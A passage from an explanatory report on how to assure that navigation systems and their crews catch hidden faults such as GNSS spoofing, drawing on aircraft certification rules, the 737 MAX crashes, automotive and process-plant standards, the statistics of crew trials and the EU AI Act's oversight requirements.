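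The skills needed after GNSS fails may also fade. INTERTANKO calls navigation without reliable GNSS a "vanishing" skill and has proposed making it a required competence for officers under the international convention on seafarers' training. The concern is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument that manual skills deteriorate without use. But INTERTANKO gives no measurements of how quickly officers lose the skill, so there is no firm basis for choosing between monthly and yearly drills.

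Pilots with well-practised backup skills still need beacons to use them. EASA asks national authorities to keep landing beams and ground beacons working as required. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, recommends that states review which aircraft equipment may be out of order at departure, so that aircraft can still use the minimum network of beacons. EASA lets an aircraft with broken backup equipment make one flight into an affected area if it needs to reach a place where technicians can repair the equipment.

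## What evidence would justify relying on the system and its operators?

The best evidence would come from trials in which ordinary crews face hidden faults without warning, including the kinds of fault that the automatic checks miss. Few such trials exist, and they are small. Even a trial of 30 crews with no misses would show only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. Safety standards often assume that operators will respond correctly, even though nobody has tested this realistically. That assumption failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, in two crashes that killed 346 people. Deliberate deception needs a different argument from accidental faults, because an attacker chooses the fault, so its past frequency does not limit how likely it is.

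### Integrity risk

Navigation engineers use three figures to define how trustworthy a position must be. The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error exceeding that limit and a warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the limit and no warning follows in time. For an approach that uses satellites for horizontal guidance only, ICAO's standards set an alert limit of 556 m, a time to alert of 10 seconds and an integrity risk of one in ten million per hour.

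These figures apply only to the stated use. An unnoticed error of 300 m is acceptable on that approach, but it could put a ship aground in a channel 200 m wide.

A receiver cannot measure its true position error, so it calculates an upper bound, called the protection level, and warns the crew when this bound exceeds the alert limit. The bound holds only for the faults its designers considered. False signals that are consistent with each other can pass the RAIM check, and the receiver may then calculate a small protection level for a position that is miles from the true one.

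Integrity risk also covers only the warning, not how operators respond to it. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* gave a warning, but the ship still ran aground. Assurance, the evidence and argument that a system and its operators are safe enough for a stated use, has to include the operators' response.

### Multiplying three probabilities

The usual safety argument multiplies three numbers:

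risk = P(fault) × P(monitor misses it) × P(operator misses it)

If a fault begins once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses one in 1,000 and the operator misses one in ten, a fault gets past both once in 100 million hours.

This is correct only if the last number is the operator's miss rate for faults that the monitor has already missed. Usually nobody has measured that rate. An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Of 10,000 faults, 9,900 are sudden and 100 grow slowly. The monitor misses 0.1% of the sudden faults and half of the slow ones. Operators working without a monitor would miss 5% of the sudden faults and 80% of the slow ones.

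| | Sudden faults | Slow faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The monitor misses | about 10 | 50 | about 60 |
| Operators alone would miss | 495 | 80 | 575 |
| Both miss | about 0.5 | 40 | about 40 |

Over all faults, the monitor misses 0.6% and the operators miss 5.75%. Multiplying these averages predicts that about 3.4 in every 10,000 faults will get past both, but the true figure is about 40, 12 times as many. The operators miss about two-thirds of the faults that the monitor misses, because most of those are slow.

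A better monitor can also make operators worse at catching the faults it misses. Suppose an upgrade cuts the monitor's misses to a tenth. Operators see fewer failures and check less often, so they miss 60% of the remaining faults instead of 20%. The total risk then falls by a factor of about 3.3, rather than the factor of 10 it would have fallen by if operators had still missed only 20%.

Deception undermines the argument further. Let p(f) be the share of faults that are of type f, m(f) the monitor's miss rate for that type, and o(f) the operators' miss rate for the faults of that type that the monitor missed. The chance that a fault gets past both is then:

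accidental faults: Σ p(f) m(f) o(f)

capable attacker: the largest value of m(f) o(f)

In the example, an accidental fault gets past both about 0.4% of the time. An attacker who uses only slow errors succeeds 40% of the time and can try again after failing, although a failed attempt may make the crew more alert.

The probability of an attack is just as hard to estimate. A sea route may have no spoofing for ten years and then have it every day once a war begins. Interference statistics help with planning a voyage or flight, but they can't support a claim that a crew will be deceived less than once in a billion hours.

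A sounder method is to assume that the deception has already happened and show that the vehicle would remain safe. Aircraft engineers already reason this way about some accidents. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule for airliners, explains that engineers should assume single failures occur, however improbable. Engineers also generally assume that outside events such as bird strikes occur, without giving them a probability.

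### How aircraft rules credit the crew

The main US rule, 14 C.F.R. § 25.1309, links the permitted probability of a failure to its effect. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote. Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours and "remote" to mean about once in 100,000 flight hours. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) also gives the billion-hour figure for aircraft electronics.

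A failure's class depends partly on how the crew is expected to respond. A failure is major if it raises the workload significantly but the crew can cope, and hazardous if the workload is so high that the crew cannot be relied on to do its tasks accurately or completely. Assuming that the crew will prevent a catastrophe can therefore raise a failure's permitted frequency by a factor of 10,000.

The FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, lists crew procedures for use "after failure detection" as one element of fail-safe design. That wording gives no obvious basis for counting on a crew to handle a fault that nobody has detected.

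The 2024 rule is stricter about failures that go undetected when they occur. Manufacturers must eliminate the significant ones as far as practical or shorten the time they can last. If two failures could together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If a spare sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and only an inspection reveals the failure, mechanics would have to inspect it about every 100 hours. The rule makes such inspections mandatory where safety depends on them.

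These requirements apply to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs. They might not have prevented the Malaysia Airlines upset, because the first accelerometer failure did not meet the rule's definition of hidden. The 777 reported that failure to ground staff.

The rule also requires some of the announcements that operators need. The flight controls must alert the crew when they enter a mode that significantly degrades normal handling. Systems that affect the loads on the aircraft's structure must, as far as practicable, report certain failures before flight, including some that make the remaining system less reliable. The aircraft must also alert the crew to unsafe conditions in time for them to act. However, a system that has accepted false data does not detect an unsafe condition, so it gives no alert.

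This assessment mostly excludes deliberate deception. The FAA says the external events covered do not include sabotage or similar intentional acts, and it handles cybersecurity through other certification requirements. A manufacturer can therefore probably satisfy § 25.1309 without showing what a crew would do if given a false but consistent GPS position.

A separate rule, § 25.1302, covers crew error. It requires equipment to behave predictably and, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) offers a method for predicting these errors. The method covers omissions by qualified crews in normal and abnormal conditions, so an analyst could apply it to a crew that fails to notice a wrong position. But a list of plausible errors does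 not show how often crews make them.

### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high. It did this by moving the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS. The problem was too little sensor fusion, but the case matters here because the design relied on pilots to deal with a false activation.

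Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as major, partly on the basis of simulator tests. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
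- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorized.

In the tests, engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and the control column became heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading also shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ.

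Three crews encountered the real fault, and each responded differently. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several automatic trim movements before noticing their pattern. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew used manual trim and landed safely.

On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew faced more than 20 automatic trim movements in six minutes. They countered them with the trim switches but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people aboard died.

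On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and all 157 people aboard died.

All three crews noticed a problem and tried to counter it, so they would have passed a test of detection alone. They differed in how they diagnosed the fault and what they did next. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response.

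The "major" classification also affected the design. Under the 1988 guidance, engineers generally could not treat a single failure as extremely improbable. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, a system that one faulty sensor could trigger would probably have been unacceptable.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that manufacturers of all US airliner types consider every alert a fault could set off when they assume crews will respond immediately and correctly. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for diagnostic tools that direct crews to the most urgent action. The NTSB noted that a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error is with a particular design.

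The industry has responded slowly. GAMA (2023) made 15 recommendations, on subjects such as pilot response times and how to choose representative pilots for tests. In its 2024 rule, the FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none from the 2019 report. But one of the four, from 2014, calls for manufacturers to justify their assumptions, and the FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on this.

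### Credit for drivers and plant operators

Carmakers rate drivers' ability to avoid harm more explicitly. Under ISO 26262, engineers classify a hazard by its severity, its controllability, and how often the driving situation occurs. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and otherwise difficult to control. For the most severe hazards in the most common situations, each step up in controllability lowers the required rigour of development by one level. Overestimating drivers can therefore weaken the design, as overestimating pilots did on the 737 MAX.

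In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. By this scale, the situation was difficult to control even with a clear view of the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, however. The limits of a system working as designed, such as a camera that cannot see in glare, fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

Process plants usually limit how much they rely on operators. In layer-of-protection analysis, a common method in the industry, engineers estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. They typically assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. To justify relying on the response even that much, they need a clear alarm, enough time to respond, a written procedure and trained operators. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. If a stuck level sensor causes a tank to overfill,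 engineers can't count an alarm from the same sensor as a safeguard.

By the same reasoning, an operator should get no credit for detecting a hidden fault unless some other cue would prompt a check. This standard is stricter than the aircraft rules and fits the experimental evidence better. It may be too strict for a ship whose officers compare radar with the chart every few minutes, since that routine can reveal a fault without any alarm. But the shipping company would need evidence that its officers follow the routine.

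Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, criticize safety analyses for traditionally including the operator only as a safeguard against other hazards, although "humans fail too". They want engineers to also model how people fail, but acknowledge that such models are much harder to build than models of machines.

### What 30 crews can show

Testing crews is the most direct way to measure the operator's part of the argument. Suppose that 30 crews each face the same hidden fault and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

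(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Crews who miss this fault almost one time in ten would still produce a perfect result in one such test out of 20. For larger tests, the miss rate that would do the same is about 3 divided by the number of crews.

| Crews tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
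| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 30 crews would raise the limit to about 15%. ISO 26262's guidance uses the same arithmetic: 20 successful drivers out of 20 demonstrate a controllability of about 85%. This is below the 90% needed for "normally controllable", so engineers also have to rely on judgment.

Giving each of 30 crews ten faults is not equivalent to testing 300 crews, because people who have just missed one fault become more alert to the next, as the students did in Bahner and colleagues' life-support experiment. The limit also applies only to the fault tested and to crews like those who took the test. If 30 rested crews catch a jump of half a mile, that is little evidence that a tired officer would notice a drift of 0.2 m/s.

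A test of realistic size can therefore support a claim that operators catch nine faults out of ten, but not 99 out of 100. If faults begin once in 100,000 hours, the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours, and operators catch nine in ten of the faults the monitor misses, then the monitor must miss no more than one fault in 1,000. Showing that would take about 3,000 simulated faults without a miss. Software can easily run that many simulations, but they would cover only the faults somebody thought to include.

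### Testing crews with hidden faults

The 737 MAX tests show why researchers should inject a fault at the sensor rather than simulate only its final effect. A false GPS position, for example, should reach the chart, autopilot, clock and terrain warnings as it would in service, so that the crew sees the same mixture of alerts and normal readings.

For a simulator trial to be useful, the crews should also not know that it is about faults. Some runs should have no fault, since a crew that distrusts everything would catch every fault but also abandon many safe approaches. The faults should include slow ones that the monitor misses. Researchers should record when the crew first suspects a problem, when it identifies the bad source and when the vehicle is safe, because a crew can succeed at one and fail at another.

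None of the experiments described earlier has all these features. For example, the false signal in Gontar and colleagues' experiment was sudden, and the drone operators at Duke University received a notification after every attack.

Trials at sea or in flight add real weather, fatigue and distractions. Engineers can feed false data into the receiver through a cable, which avoids transmitting signals that could deceive other vessels or aircraft. A safety officer with a separate position source must be ready to stop the trial. Measuring how often officers miss an attack takes many voyages with officers who do not expect one, so a single demonstration, like the one on the yacht in 2013, would not be enough.

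Red teams, who try to defeat a system as an attacker would, look for the combination of false data and timing that is most likely to succeed. Their tests therefore represent a deliberate attack better than a random sample of faults does. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the team may have had too little time or skill.

Another approach is to rely less on the operator. Hobbs and Li, who write about US Air Force systems, recommend a simple, well-understood monitor that can override a more complex controller, whether a neural network or a person. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works this way. It takes over only when a human pilot would already have acted, and the Air Force credits it with saving 13 pilots. Hobbs and Li also warn that ordinary redundancy may not suit AI, which can fail in unusual ways. Such a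 monitor still needs correct data about the aircraft's position and the terrain, so the same hidden fault can affect both the monitor and the controller.

### Operating limits and resilient receivers

A company can also state the conditions in which the evidence applies and require crews to change their method of navigation outside them. The rule for when to change should depend on something the crew can observe. For example, a rule to take a radar fix every ten minutes within five miles of a shoal works whether or not anybody suspects a problem. A rule to stop relying on GNSS when it is being spoofed would not help a crew that cannot detect the spoofing.

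A simple calculation can set the interval between checks. Suppose that a ship passes half a nautical mile from a shoal, and its monitor can miss a false drift of up to 2 knots. The error could use up the margin in 15 minutes. If the crew needs five minutes to notice the discrepancy and turn, it must check at least every ten minutes. The calculation requires a tested figure for the drift that the monitor can miss, but not an estimate of how often spoofing occurs.

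For the equipment, the US Department of Homeland Security has published the *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework* (PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing). It defines four levels of resilience by what happens during and after an attack or other disruption:

| Level | What the equipment must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recover after the threat has gone |
| 2 | Keep providing a position or time during the threat, though it may get steadily worse |
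| 3 | Keep the loss of accuracy within bounds during the threat |
| 4 | Continue without any loss of accuracy |

Higher levels require the equipment to keep one corrupted source from affecting the others, to compare sources and to use different technologies. These requirements directly address common-source error. The framework is voluntary, and its levels describe the equipment, not the crew. A ship with a level 1 receiver may still follow a false position until the attack ends.

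### Safety cases and evidence from service

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. If it relies on the operator to detect hidden faults, it should identify the cue that would reveal each fault, the source of that cue, the time available, and test results for crews like those who will do the job. If a fault has no such cue, the case should not rely on the operator to detect it. The case should also count false alarms, since an alert can't help a crew that has switched it off.

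Service experience can test safety claims, but slowly. If a fleet completes T hours without an accident from a hidden fault, the rate of such accidents is below 3/T per hour, with 95% confidence. One million hours therefore support a limit of about three accidents per million hours. Demonstrating a rate below one per billion hours would take three billion hours without such an accident, during which the software, the crews and the threats would all change.

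Near misses accumulate faster than accidents. After each voyage, a company can compare recorded GNSS positions with radar data to find errors that nobody reported. Dividing the number of errors that crews caught by the total number of errors would give a detection rate, which accident reports cannot provide. The radar data would have to be independent of GNSS, and the company would have to avoid punishing officers for errors they missed.

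Public authorities are still short of such data. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and possible remedies. The FAA had no formal risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems the GAO examined, according to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026).

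The FAA also lacked a defined capability to detect all such threats in real time. It can therefore investigate incidents only after somebody reports them, as the GAO points out, although suitable monitoring tools exist. This is a particular weakness for hidden faults, because a crew that does not notice a false position will not report it.

The GAO also found weaknesses in text messaging between pilots and controllers. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a clearance. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the GAO's recommendations on the FAA's behalf, but carrying them out will take time. The GAO reviewed the FAA's systems and its cooperation with others, but not how well pilots detect false data.

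### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override or stop the system. This duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

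The duty will apply to vehicles only indirectly. For cars, marine equipment and aviation, the Act leaves the details to the EU's existing safety laws, and regulators must take the oversight requirements into account when they add AI rules to those laws. Systems used exclusively for military purposes are exempt. The Act does not set a required detection rate, so a provider could supply a stop button and a clear manual without showing how often a person would notice that the system was wrong.

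| Practice | Legal status in December 2026 | How far anyone has tested it with operators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on undetected failures in airliners | Required for new US designs | It does not depend on crews |
| Evaluation of crew error (§ 25.1302) | Required for new US designs | Pilots take part in evaluations, but no rule sets a pass rate for hidden faults |
| Tests with every alert that a fault causes | NTSB recommendation | The 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving alerts out |
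| Hidden-fault trials with unwarned crews | Proposed | Small simulator experiments, mostly with obvious faults |
| Red teams that include the crew | Proposed | A few demonstrations, such as the yacht |
| Operating limits with an exit rule | Partly required, depending on the vehicle | Little evidence of whether crews follow them under spoofing |
| Homeland Security resilience levels | Voluntary | They apply to equipment only |
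| Real-time monitoring of interference by the FAA | GAO recommendation, accepted | Tools exist, but their effect on crews is unknown |
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Law, but not yet in application | No required detection rate |
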